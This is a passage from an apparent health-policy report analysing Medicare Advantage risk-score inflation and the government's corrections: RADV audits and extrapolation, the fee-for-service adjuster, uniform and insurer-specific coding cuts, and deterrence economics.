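The plan's true debt could then plausibly be between $3.3 million and $20.7 million. An auditor who wants to be almost certain of not taking too much can demand the lowest figure, which is still more than 50 times what the plan would repay without extrapolation.

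CMS first proposed extrapolating in 2010, and in 2012 it announced that it would start with the audits for 2011. It never issued final results under that method. In 2018 it proposed a regulation on extrapolation, which it adopted in 2023, but only for payments from 2018 onwards. For 2011 to 2017 it would collect only for the enrollees in the samples. CMS had estimated that the contracts it audited for 2011 to 2013 received $650 million in improper payments, so it knew it was giving up a large sum. It said that releasing years of extrapolated findings at once could overwhelm the appeals system. From 2018 onwards it expected to recover about $479 million for each year it audited.

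Humana, one of the largest MA insurers, sued. On 25 September 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down parts of the 2023 rule, including extrapolation, according to *Tending the Embers*, by the actuarial firm Wakely. The government appealed in November 2025. It has said that it will obey the order while it stands, but it has continued to open audits. *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the agency as largely pressing forward with the faster audits it announced in May 2025.

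On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed new audit rules as part of an anti-fraud package called CRUSH (Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare). EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that the agency estimates the changes could bring in an average of $9 billion per payment year. That is about 19 times the estimate in the 2023 rule. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS expects the whole package to save $90 billion over ten years. The audits would apparently supply most of those savings, though the two estimates may not cover the same years.

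The $9 billion estimate makes sense only if CMS can extrapolate from the enrollees it samples. Without extrapolation, if CMS audited 200 people in each of 700 contracts and recovered the 2007 average of $1,840 per person, it would collect about $258 million. Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously. Humana's shares fell 13 percent and UnitedHealth's 10 percent two days after the proposal, according to a market commentary quoted in EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026).

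CMS is taking comments on the proposal until 19 January 2027 and has set no date for a final rule. For now, a plan must have a medical record supporting every diagnosis it reports, and it must return the payment if it learns that a diagnosis is unsupported. CMS can still audit contracts and collect overpayments for the enrollees it samples. But the 2023 provisions on extrapolation have no force unless the government wins its appeal, which was still before the Fifth Circuit in late May 2026. CMS has maintained since 2018 that it can extrapolate without a regulation, so a new rule or a ruling on appeal may not end the dispute.

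### Samples aimed at likely errors

When auditors check a random sample, they spend most of their time on diagnoses that turn out to be correct. CMS has therefore moved towards samples that contain more errors. One insurer, commenting on the audits for 2014, asked for details of the regression model that CMS had used to predict payment errors, and complained that the method seemed designed to pick people with coding mistakes. CMS replied that future audits would concentrate on the contracts and diagnoses that statistical modelling identified as most likely to be wrong. It might sample only people with a particular group of diagnoses, such as the three categories of diabetes.

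Auditors find more errors in these samples for the same work, but the results support narrower conclusions. Suppose a contract has 10,000 enrollees and a model flags 1,000 of them. Of those flagged, 70 percent have an unsupported diagnosis, compared with 5 percent of the rest.

| Group | Enrollees | With an unsupported diagnosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
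| Whole contract | 10,000 | 1,150 | 11.5% |

An auditor who samples only flagged people will find an error rate of about 70 percent. That rate correctly gives 700 errors among the 1,000 flagged people, but applying it to the whole contract gives 7,000, about six times too many. CMS's rule avoids this overestimate by extrapolating only to the group from which the auditors drew the sample. To estimate the other 450 errors, CMS would also have to check some people whom the model did not flag.

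Results from flagged cases are also harder to compare over time. If the error rate in these cases rises from 60 to 70 percent, plans may be reporting more false diagnoses, or the model may have become better at detecting them. These audits also tend to miss underpayments, because the model is meant to flag people whose scores are too high. An overseer who wants to estimate average inflation, for instance to set a uniform cut, therefore needs a random sample as well.

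The health department's Inspector General runs similar audits, many of which examine only certain diagnosis codes. In September 2026 the office published audits of two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. It found that both had often exaggerated how ill their members were, and it put the overpayments at almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

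That is 13 times what CMS recovered from 37 contracts for 2007. The figure almost certainly rests on extrapolation, because at $1,840 per person the inspectors would otherwise have had to find errors in the records of about 98,000 people. The inspectors identified this money, but CMS has to collect it. Under the 2023 rule, CMS would treat the Inspector General's extrapolated findings the same way as its own, so the Texas ruling puts these sums in doubt too.

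### The fee-for-service adjuster

Insurers have a more basic objection to the audits, which they first raised in 2010. The price of each diagnosis is based on claims in traditional (fee-for-service) Medicare, where CMS has little reason to check whether the diagnoses are right. Insurers argue that false diagnoses in those claims make the prices too low, so CMS should not demand error-free records from the plans paid at those prices.

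Suppose that claims in traditional Medicare list diabetes for 100 people, but only 80 of them have it. Each of the 80 costs an extra $1,000 a year, and the other 20 cost nothing extra. Together the 100 people cost an extra $80,000, so the model sets the price of a diabetes diagnosis at $800.

Insurers want a fee-for-service adjuster as the remedy, which Business Law Today describes as a permitted level of error, with CMS recovering only the overpayments above it. In this example, the adjuster would let a plan keep the payment for 20 false diagnoses in every 100. The table shows three plans that each report 100 cases of diabetes.

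| True cases | False cases | Actual extra cost | Payment before audit | After a full audit | After an audit with the adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 | $80,000 |
| 60 | 40 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $48,000 | $64,000 |
| 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The first plan makes errors as often as traditional Medicare does, and before the audit its payment exactly covers its costs. A full audit leaves it $16,000 short. The adjuster removes that shortfall and brings the second plan's payment close to its costs. But it does nothing for the third plan, which reports only true cases and is $20,000 short with or without an audit. Such an adjuster compensates plans for a low price only if they make mistakes.

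The problem in the example is the price. If CMS used accurate data to set it at $1,000 and then removed every false diagnosis, all three plans would receive exactly what their members cost. Insurers recognised this option from the start and asked CMS either to raise the rates or to relax the standard for records.

CMS accepted the idea of an adjuster in 2012 and said it would calculate the size from a review of traditional Medicare's records. In 2018 it published the study, concluded that errors in those claims had no systematic effect on payments to plans, and dropped the adjuster. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology* gives the two numbers central to the dispute. The error rate for individual claims could be 40 percent or higher, but for a given condition, the median share of people with a wrong diagnosis was 2 percent.

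Both numbers can be right, because a person with a chronic illness usually has several claims that mention it, and one good record is enough to support the diagnosis. If each claim independently had a 40 percent chance of lacking support, the chance that all four of a person's claims lacked it would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. The model prices people's conditions, so the error rate per person is the one that matters. If that rate were 2 percent, the price in the example would be $980 instead of $800. A plan with the same error rate as traditional Medicare would end up 2 percent short after a full audit, rather than the 20 percent shown in the table.

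The insurers make a legal argument as well as an arithmetical one. The Medicare statute requires "actuarial equivalence", which they take to mean that a plan should receive what its members would have cost in traditional Medicare. In a brief supporting Humana, America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (2026) argue that the data used to build a risk model and the data used to apply it must be reasonably consistent. They say that holding only the second set to a strict standard would lead CMS to underpay every plan it audits. They also object that insurers had no chance to comment on CMS's final reason for dropping the adjuster. CMS had proposed dropping it because its study found no need for one, but justified the final rule by arguing that equivalence does not apply to audits at all.

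CMS took that argument from a federal appeals court in Washington, which held in 2021 that equivalence governs how CMS calculates payments and does not limit a plan's duty to return money for unsupported diagnoses. A lower court had ruled the opposite way in 2018. CMS also thought that, because Congress had ordered the across-the-board cut, it was unreasonable to read the same law as requiring CMS to give back part of what its audits recover. The insurers conclude the opposite from the cut, saying Congress ordered it because it wanted payments in the two programmes to match.

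The insurers are right that a price fitted to faulty data can be wrong for a plan with clean data. But if only about 2 percent of people have a false diagnosis for a typical condition, an adjuster should be small. CMS found overpayment rates of 5 to 8 percent for 2011 to 2013, which suggests that there would still be something to recover after the adjustment. Traditional Medicare's records are also missing diagnoses, as MedPAC describes, and this pushes prices the other way. An adjuster that allowed for the false diagnoses and ignored the missing ones would correct only the error that costs insurers money.

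### Delay and the burden on small plans

CMS began its audits of payments for 2019 in June 2025. Those payments depended on diagnoses from 2018, so plans had to find records that were about seven years old. Some of the doctors who wrote them will have moved, retired or died. Commenters on the 2023 rule asked CMS to allow for this and to finish audits within two years of the treatment.

The dispute itself accounts for part of the delay. CMS took more than four years to turn its 2018 proposal into a final rule, while it released the data behind its study, repeated the analysis and extended the comment period. In January 2026, Ferraina wrote that recoveries for 2011 to 2013 would "begin soon". CMS published its instructions for the 2020 audits in March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026).

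In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract and quickly complete the audits for 2018 to 2024. It gave plans three months to supply records, down from five, and cut the number of records allowed for each condition from five to two. After insurers complained, it restored the five months and agreed to start new audits only about once every three months. It kept the two-record limit, which saves work for everyone but gives plans fewer chances to prove a true diagnosis when their paperwork is poor.

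Small contracts bear more of this burden relative to their size. A sample of 201 people is 40 percent of a contract with 500 members and 0.04 percent of one with 500,000. CMS now varies the sample from 35 to 200 people, and small contracts will rarely face the largest sample. Smaller samples make the work more proportionate but the result less reliable, because precision depends mostly on the number of people sampled and very little on the size of the contract.

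If auditors sampled 35 people instead of 201 and found the same average error and spread as in the earlier example, the 99 percent confidence interval would run from about −$220 to $820 per person, so they could not be confident that the plan owed anything. CMS would have to accept a higher risk of charging small plans too much, recover nothing from most of them, or sample from groups where errors are common enough to detect with 35 people.

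### Diagnoses that pass an audit

Faster audits with extrapolation could recover far more money, but they would still pass true diagnoses that traditional Medicare would probably not have recorded, such as Mr. Smith's obesity.

Suppose a plan reports an average score of 1.20 for members who would average 1.00 in traditional Medicare. Unsupported diagnoses account for 0.05 of the difference, and diagnoses like Mr. Smith's account for 0.15. If CMS checked every member's records and made no mistakes, the score would fall to 1.15. The 5.9 percent cut would then bring it to 1.08. An insurer that documents every diagnosis it finds would lose little in RADV audits, however much its scores exceed traditional Medicare's.

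An insurer may also report fewer diagnoses than traditional Medicare would, yet have some that no record supports. If its score is 0.95 and unsupported diagnoses make up 0.03 of that, an audit lowers it to 0.92, further from the traditional Medicare level of 1.00. CMS would reply that a diagnosis without a record was never a valid reason to pay. That is a sound rule for deciding what an insurer may keep, but the audit result doesn't measure how much the insurer inflates its scores compared with traditional Medicare.

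This makes it harder to decide which contracts to audit. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, advised CMS to concentrate on contracts with the highest coding intensity and leave out those with low intensity. High-intensity contracts are sensible places to look for large sums, but if a contract's scores are high because its staff search old charts thoroughly, auditors may find that the records support the diagnoses. The office also advised choosing contracts that had failed earlier audits, which is a more direct sign of unsupported diagnoses.

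### AI in coding and auditing

CMS plans to use AI to get through its backlog. Ferraina describes a tool that will help coders review medical records, and promises that CMS will test it fully before using it in audits. Certified human coders will make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding, which protects plans if the software wrongly flags a diagnosis as unsupported. It protects the government less if coders rely on the tool to choose which records to examine closely, because they won't catch unsupported diagnoses that it fails to flag.

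Plans have the same kind of technology and more reason to use it early. Software that searches charts for unreported illnesses can also search for reported illnesses that lack support, and CMS wrote that plans' compliance systems should be able to find both. But finding unreported illnesses raises a plan's payments, while finding unsupported ones lowers them. Hall Render's *CMS Issues Sweeping Anti-Fraud RFI Under New CRUSH Initiative* (2026) notes that in early 2026 CMS asked for ideas on regulating AI in coding, among many other subjects.

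AI tools that write doctors' notes during a visit may have a larger effect on audits, because they fill in the details that auditors look for. If the notes are accurate, fewer diagnoses will lack support and CMS will recover less, while risk scores stay the same or rise. If the software adds a condition that the patient does not have, and the doctor signs the note without noticing, a valid record will support the false diagnosis. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a laboratory result or a prescription, to detect the error.

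## How much incentive to inflate is left under each correction?

An insurer deciding whether to search for another diagnosis weighs the extra payment against the cost of the search and the risk of having to repay the money. An across-the-board cut reduces the extra payment, while audits increase the chance that the insurer will have to repay it. A short calculation shows how strongly each one discourages inflation.

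### What one more dollar is worth

If the government cuts every score by a fixed share δ, an insurer keeps 1 − δ of each extra dollar that inflating its scores would otherwise bring. A 5.9 percent cut leaves it 94 cents. With that cut, finding Mr. Smith's obesity in an old chart brings his plan $1,968 a year instead of $2,092. Even the 12.8 percent cut that would have offset average inflation in 2024 leaves 87 cents. Subtracting a fixed number of points instead of a percentage leaves the whole dollar, because the insurer loses the same number of points whatever it reports.

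Only a cut of 100 percent would bring the payoff to zero, and then Medicare would pay the plans nothing.

Under audits, the insurer keeps the dollar if nobody checks it. Let p be the probability that auditors detect the inflation, in which case the insurer returns the dollar and pays a penalty of f times the gain. Its expected payoff is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−f) = 1 − p(1 + f)

Inflation is no longer profitable once p(1 + f) reaches 1, where p is the probability that an inflated score is detected and f is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. If the insurer only has to return what it gained, f is zero and auditors must detect every inflated score. If they miss some, the penalty must be large enough to offset what the insurer keeps from those cases.

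| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, on top of repayment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 33% | 2 times |
| 50% | equal to the gain |
| 100% | none |

Inflating scores also costs money, so a smaller cut or weaker audits can remove the incentive. If each dollar of inflation costs c to produce, inflation stops being profitable under a cut when 1 − δ falls to c, and under audits when p(1 + f) reaches 1 − c. For chart reviews c is probably small, since reading one file can add almost $2,000 a year.

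The economist Gary Becker introduced a model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) in which a person compares the gain from an offence with the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Because catching offenders costs more than fining them, a government can save money by catching fewer and fining them more. Robert Townsend (1979) studied contracts in which one side can see the truth and the other has to pay to verify it. In his model, a lender inspects only borrowers who report being unable to repay in full. Applied to risk scores, this means checking only the reports that raise a payment.

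With a 5 percent chance of detection and no penalty, audits leave insurers 95 cents of each dollar gained by inflating, about as much as the present cut does. Reducing the incentive further with a larger cut (δ) takes money from every insurer, including those with accurate, well-documented scores. Those insurers lose nothing from a higher chance of detection (p) or a larger penalty (f), as long as the auditors make no mistakes.

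### What RADV deters

RADV has no penalty of its own, so f is zero and everything depends on how much of the inflated payment CMS expects to get back. Take a contract with 50,000 members, all eligible for the sample, and suppose that CMS audits 5 percent of contracts and 201 people in each. If CMS collects only for those 201, the insurer's expected loss on $100 of unsupported payment is:

$100 × 0.05 × 201 / 50,000 = $0.02

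Extrapolating to the whole contract, or auditing more contracts, changes the result as follows.

| Contracts audited | CMS collects for | Expected loss per $100 | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | the 201 sampled | $0.02 | about 5,000 times the gain |
| All | the 201 sampled | $0.40 | about 250 times |
| 5% | the whole contract | $5 | 19 times |
| All | the whole contract | $100 | none |

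Auditing every contract without extrapolation hardly matters to a large insurer, but it is a real threat to one with only a few hundred members.

The last row is also too optimistic. If CMS demanded only the low end of a 99 percent confidence interval, it would collect $82 per person in the earlier example instead of the best estimate of $300. The insurer would keep 73 cents of each unsupported dollar even if an audit were certain. Delay also helps the insurer. If it can earn 5 percent a year on its money and repays $100 seven years later without interest, it has in effect repaid $71.

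A correct audit never rejects a true diagnosis like Mr. Smith's obesity, so the insurer keeps the full payment for it, however large the penalty. The uniform cut reduces the incentive to add such diagnoses only a little, but that is still more than the strictest audit does.

### Where fraud law adds a penalty

The federal False Claims Act supplies the penalty that RADV lacks. The government can recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, plus a fine for each claim. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth, and an insurer that discovers an overpayment and knowingly keeps it can also be liable. Leaving the fines aside, triple damages make f equal to 2, so inflation stays profitable until the chance of detection reaches one in three. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is 15 cents per dollar of overpayment.

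Detection under this law doesn't depend on CMS's audit schedule, because employees who know what happened can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The sums are large enough to matter to an insurer. CAHPR's *Medicare News*, a list of press coverage from a health policy centre at Brown University, includes a $342 million payment by a Medicare Advantage company in June 2026, during a billing investigation, and a $2 billion fraud case against UnitedHealth. But the government has to prove what the insurer knew, which is harder than showing that a record is missing. An insurer that was merely careless may only have to repay the money.

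### If the cut followed average inflation

The 5.9 percent cut has stayed the same since 2018, whatever insurers do. If CMS reset the cut to match average score inflation, total payments would stay correct, but each insurer's payment would depend on how its competitors behave.

In this example, ten insurers are the same size, each insurer's members deserve an average score of 1.00, and an overseer subtracts the average inflation from every score. The table shows how far each insurer's final score is from the correct one.

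| | Insurer J | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody inflates | 0 | 0 |
| The other nine inflate by 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| All ten inflate by 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

If J joins the others and inflates by 0.20, the average rises by 0.02. The overseer subtracts that increase from every insurer's score, so J gains 0.18 and the other nine lose 0.02 each. In general, an insurer with a share s of all members keeps 1 − s of each dollar it adds. If the overseer divides by the average instead of subtracting it, as CMS would, an insurer with average inflation keeps (1 − δ)(1 − s), where δ is the cut. At the 9.3 percent cut needed for 2026, it keeps 90 cents of each dollar if it has 1 percent of members and 63 cents if it has 30 percent.

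J would gain the same 0.18 by inflating if all its competitors were honest. Their inflation makes it expensive for J to stay honest, but doesn't increase what J gains by inflating. An insurer that stays honest when doing so costs it nothing may not be able to afford to once its payments are 18 percent too low. When all ten insurers inflate, their payments are correct again, but each is also paying for chart reviews.

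In practice, the average would also be out of date. MedPAC's 2026 report had actual risk scores only up to 2024, so an insurer that began inflating its scores this year could collect the full gain for about two years before the cut reflected that inflation.

### Does the present cut make low coders inflate?

*Top-down management can't fix upcoding in Medicare Advantage*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, argues that even the fixed cut may be counterproductive. Its evidence is an analogy with credit cards. Studies found that a legal ceiling on interest rates led cheaper lenders to raise their rates to the ceiling, because it helped lenders coordinate prices and seemed to give them permission to charge that much. CEI reasons that insurers that never inflated will likewise start, to make up for the cut.

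The formula doesn't directly support this, since the cut slightly lowers the return on inflation for all insurers, including low coders. The analogy is also loose, because a lender may not charge more than the ceiling, whereas an insurer may code as far above the cut as its records allow. The closest thing to a ceiling would be inflation of 6.3 percent, at which an insurer gets back exactly what the cut takes. If insurers were aiming for that level, many should be near it, but in 2024, MedPAC found eight of the ten largest at least 5 points above the cut.

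One trend does fit CEI's prediction. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* and MedPAC's figure for 2024 together suggest that the share of enrollees in plans below the cut has roughly halved since 2014. But the comparison is loose, and the share would also fall if members moved to the plans with better benefits, which tend to be the high coders. The timing also fits the prediction poorly, since MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity doubled between 2016 and 2023 while the cut barely rose. Kaiser Permanente was still coding close to traditional Medicare's level in 2021, after more than ten years of cuts, according to *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*.

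CMS applies the cut to every insurer at once, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Following the same low coders as the cut increased from 2014 to 2018 would be a better test than any of these figures. CEI's claim is possible but unproven. Low coders would have a reason to copy their competitors even without a cut, because a plan with higher scores can offer better benefits.

### Doctors who share the gain

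Insurers depend on doctors to record diagnoses, but a doctor who is paid a fee for each visit earns nothing extra for adding a diagnosis. That changes if the insurer owns the practice or the practice receives a percentage of the plan's payment. With an 80 percent share, for example, a practice would collect about 75 cents of each extra dollar after the cut. If doctors respond to these incentives, those in such practices should record more diagnoses.

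Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, looked for inflation in county averages to avoid confusing it with the health of the people who choose a private plan. If the same person gets a higher score in Medicare Advantage (MA), a county's average score should rise as more of its residents join, even if nobody's health changes. If scores were 10 percent higher in MA, for example, the average would rise by about 1 percent in a county where MA's share grew from 20 to 30 percent. They estimated that MA scores were 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people's would have been in traditional Medicare, with the highest figures for physician-owned plans. In UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually*, Geruso recommends giving less weight in the payment formula to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, which would reduce the payoff from manipulating them.

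Plans that own practices may differ from other plans in many ways, so studies of doctors who change employers are more convincing. Meyers and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, which often have financial ties to MA insurers. AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026) reports that two years later these doctors' patients had risk scores 25 percent higher, with no sign that the patients were using more care. CAHPR's own summary, in its *Working Papers*, gives a range of 25 to 35 percent and puts the excess payments at about $1.6 billion a year.

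Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Aligning Incentives or Gaming the System?*, followed individual patients in Colorado before and after an insurer bought their doctors' practice in 2017. Payments based on diagnoses rose by $998 to $1,805 per patient. According to the APCD Council's page on the paper, treatment did not increase to match, and contracts that pay a practice a fixed sum per patient could produce the same effect without a purchase. A regulator who blocked such purchases would therefore leave much of the incentive in place.

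In a larger study, researchers at Brown used records from 2016 to 2022 to compare more than 200 practices that UnitedHealth bought with similar practices that it didn't buy. After the purchases, doctors listed more conditions, though the mix of patients stayed much the same and patients were no less likely to go to hospital. Brown University School of Public Health's *When UnitedHealth bought doctor practices, Medicare Advantage spending rose* (2026) puts the extra payments at about $265 million in 2022, but most of that went to rival insurers whose members used the same practices. UnitedHealth is unlikely to have bought the practices to raise its competitors' income. Perhaps the practices had contracts that gave them a share of the rivals' payments, or perhaps doctors who learn to code thoroughly do it for all their patients, whichever insurer covers them.

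The Wall Street Journal (2024) found an even larger difference. Among people who moved from traditional Medicare to UnitedHealth's plans and saw its doctors, scores rose 55 percent in the first year, compared with 7 percent for people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to move. Kaiser Permanente is an exception to the pattern, since its coding is modest even though its doctors treat almost only its own members.

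Insurers' ownership of doctors' practices also weakens the other corrections. Insurers must spend at least 85 percent of their revenue on care and quality, which limits how much of an inflated payment they can keep as profit. AIR points out that payments to an insurer's own doctors count as care, even when the profit ends up with the same parent company. The insurer also has more control over medical charts, so it can make them agree with the diagnoses it reports, which lowers p in the audit formula.

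### Hospitals and taxpayers under audit

Nobody has run an experiment on RADV, but there is good evidence on other audits. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied private firms that Medicare hires to review hospital stays and reclaim payments for unnecessary ones. Because the firms earn a share of what they correct, they target the stays most likely to be improper, so comparing audited with unaudited hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead compared neighbouring hospitals that fell under different firms, before and after the programme expanded in 2011. Raising the share of admissions audited by one percentage point cut admissions by 2 percent, and they stayed lower after audits became less frequent.

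About 89 percent of the savings from an additional audit came from hospital stays that no longer happened, and 11 percent came from reclaimed payments. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar spent on audits. Officials had counted only the reclaimed payments when they judged whether the programme was worth its cost.

Shi used a 2013 rule to test whether hospitals were turning away people who needed care. The rule barred audits of patients who spent two midnights in hospital. Someone who arrived just after midnight was less likely to reach a second one than someone who arrived just before, and so was more likely to face an audit. Hospitals admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, up to 25 percent fewer among those of middling severity. These patients were no more likely to return within thirty days.

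Similar audits would probably affect insurers less than the hospital results suggest. A hospital that has to return a payment has already spent money treating the patient. If treatment costs 80 cents of each dollar it receives, a 20 percent chance of repayment eliminates its expected profit, even without a penalty. An insurer spends very little to add a false diagnosis to a chart, so the same chance of repayment leaves it most of its expected gain.

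Tax audits are a closer match, because leaving income off a return takes almost no effort. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of it. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that no one else reported to the authority. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported, where evasion was already close to zero.

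The same study found that higher marginal tax rates increased evasion only a little. A tax rate determines how much each hidden dollar is worth, just as δ determines how much each inflated dollar is worth. The finding is therefore some evidence that a small change in the payoff affects behavior less than a change in the chance of being caught. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reports than to moral reluctance. An insurer's diagnoses come from the insurer and doctors it pays, not from a third party. The closest equivalent to an employer's report to the tax authority would be laboratory results or prescriptions.

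Audits vary widely in how much they deter. Shi's figures imply that hospital audits deter about $8 of spending for each dollar reclaimed. Shi also cites a ratio of 7 to 1 for whistleblower lawsuits and only 42 cents per dollar for the Danish audits. Even at the hospital ratio, the $13.7 million that CMS recovered for 2007 would have come with about $110 million in deterred spending, far less than the $22 billion that MedPAC expects coding to add to payments in 2026.

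### What audits cost the honest

Audits take time and money from those who did nothing wrong. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, the hospitals in Shi's study spent $178 to $218 on administration. Most of this came from a single jump in 2011, when many of the hospitals bought software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules. Spending money on better decisions is less wasteful than spending it on arguing with auditors, but a hospital that was already careful gains little from the software.

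Auditors also make mistakes. Let e be the share of an honest insurer's payment that they would wrongly reject. Its expected loss per dollar is:

e × p(1 + f)

When inflation just stops being profitable, p(1 + f) equals 1, so an honest insurer's expected loss is e. If auditors wrongly reject 2 percent, the insurer loses 2 cents on the dollar, plus the cost of supplying records. The present cut takes 5.9 cents on the dollar from an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare, and it barely reduces the incentive to inflate.

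That 2 percent is an average, though, and under Becker's cheap combination of rare audits and heavy fines, the loss in a given year can be much larger. An honest insurer with $100 million in payments loses $2 million each year if CMS audits everyone and demands only repayment. If CMS instead audits 5 percent of insurers each year and adds a penalty of 19 times the gain, the insurer usually loses nothing, but about once in twenty years it owes $40 million. A large company could absorb that, but a small one might go bankrupt over missing paperwork, or stop reporting true diagnoses that are poorly documented.

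## Can a cut be matched to how much each party inflates?

CMS could give each insurer its own cut without reading medical records, because MedPAC already estimates coding intensity for every large insurer from data that CMS holds. It could also stop paying for the diagnoses that are easiest to inflate, or correct only the insurers whose error rates are far from the average. These policies are cheaper than thorough audits and are meant to spare honest insurers from cuts caused by other insurers' coding.

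### A separate cut for each insurer

Health Affairs Forefront's *Improving Medicare Advantage by Accounting for Large Differences in Upcoding Across Plans* (2025) proposes replacing the uniform cut with cuts that vary by insurer. CMS or Congress would first set an average cut above today's 5.9 percent. CMS would then estimate each insurer's coding intensity, initially with MedPAC's method, and sort insurers into three groups by whether they code significantly less than the average cut allows for, about as much, or significantly more. It could also split the top group into moderate and extreme coders.

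Finally, CMS's actuaries would scale the cuts to save as much in total as a uniform cut would. If higher payments to low coders used up 10 percent of the target savings, the cuts to other insurers would grow by a tenth, so a 10 percent cut would become 11 percent. CMS could also add a surcharge for high coders that rely on practices such as home visits or AI to find diagnoses. A surcharge of one-fifth would raise a 15 percent cut to 18 percent.

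How much this changes depends on the total CMS decides to save. Offsetting all coding intensity in 2024 would have taken an average cut of 12.8 percent, so the actual cut of 5.9 percent offset about 46 percent of it. Suppose CMS had kept the same total but given each insurer 46 percent of the correction its own scores needed. The table compares final scores with the correct ones for the same four cases.

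| Coding relative to traditional Medicare | Uniform 5.9% cut | Matched cuts, same total | Matched cuts, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% below | −13.4% | −4.3% | 0% |
| The same | −5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 14.7% above (the average) | +7.9% | +7.9% | 0% |
| 20% above | +12.9% | +10.8% | 0% |

Matching the cut to each insurer's inflation would exempt an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare, but it would barely change the cut for one that inflates heavily. Insurers whose inflation is below the uniform cut have only 16 percent of enrollees, so a small extra reduction for the others would cover the cost of relieving them. To remove most of the inflation, CMS would also have to raise the total cut. The proposal predicts that the largest insurers would strongly oppose matched cuts, but about half of all insurers would gain, which might split the industry's opposition.

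### When the cut depends on an insurer's own record

A matched cut also changes what inflation is worth. Risk scores become available about two years late, so an insurer that adds a dollar this year would keep it at first and lose a dollar two years later. If it can earn 5 percent a year on its money, it keeps:

1 − 1/1.05² = $0.09

Under the present cut, the insurer keeps 94 cents. If CMS matched the cuts but removed only 46 percent of the inflation, it would keep about 58 cents. It could keep more by leaving the market before the larger cut took effect, or by moving members to a contract with a clean record. Johnson's September 2026 presentation to MedPAC lists a tiered cut based on the coding level of the whole parent organisation, which would make it harder to avoid the cut by moving members.

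Grouping insurers into tiers, however, removes most of this deterrent effect. MedPAC has described a version with high, medium and low tiers, in which each tier's cut depends on the average coding of the insurers in it. An insurer with a small share of its tier barely changes that average, so it keeps nearly all of an extra dollar gained from coding unless the added coding moves it into the next tier.

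Payments change abruptly at the border between tiers. Suppose scores average 10 percent above traditional Medicare in the medium tier and 20 percent above it in the high tier, with the border at 15 percent. After the cut, an insurer at 14.9 percent would have scores 4.5 percent too high, while one at 15.1 percent would have scores 4.1 percent too low. Insurers near the border would therefore watch it closely, and an error of a fraction of a point in CMS's estimate could cost one of them more than 8 percent of its payment.

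### Insurers whose members really are sicker

MedPAC's method compares an insurer's reported scores with a demographic prediction. If CMS corrected each insurer fully by that measure, the reported diagnoses would cancel out:

final average = reported average ÷ (reported average ÷ demographic prediction) = demographic prediction

Diagnoses would still affect how an insurer's payment was divided among its members, but not the total. Insurers could not gain by inflating, but they also would not receive more for members who were unusually ill. An insurer whose members are 10 percent sicker than their demographics suggest, and that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does, would report an average score of 1.10 and be paid for 1.00, which is 9 percent too little. It would then have a reason to avoid sick people, which risk adjustment exists to prevent.

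Some plans don't fit the demographic assumption. MedPAC's comparison of insurers leaves out special plans that enroll only people with particular chronic conditions. Johnson also found signs that current scores miss some differences in illness. He adjusted plans' 2024 bids to cover their members for risk scores and local costs, and the bid at the 90th percentile was still about 40 percent higher than the one at the 10th. Efficiency, overheads and profit explain some of that gap, but Johnson thinks some plans may bid high because their scores understate how costly their members are. If such a plan also had high scores, a matched cut would leave it even worse off.

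CMS could reduce this risk by correcting only part of each insurer's estimated inflation, or by estimating illness from death rates, as *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* does. A partial correction lets insurers keep more of the reward for inflating, and death rates are a poor measure of illnesses that are costly but rarely fatal.

### Removing the easiest diagnoses

The V28 risk model targets diagnoses instead of insurers. For example, it no longer pays for angina, a type of chest pain, which the fifth of contracts that coded most intensively had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. For other conditions, V28 still pays but no longer pays more for severe cases. The highest-coding contracts had reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for similar people, so V28 pays the same amount for diabetes with or without complications.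 A plan can still gain by adding diabetes to a patient's record, but not by recording complications as well.

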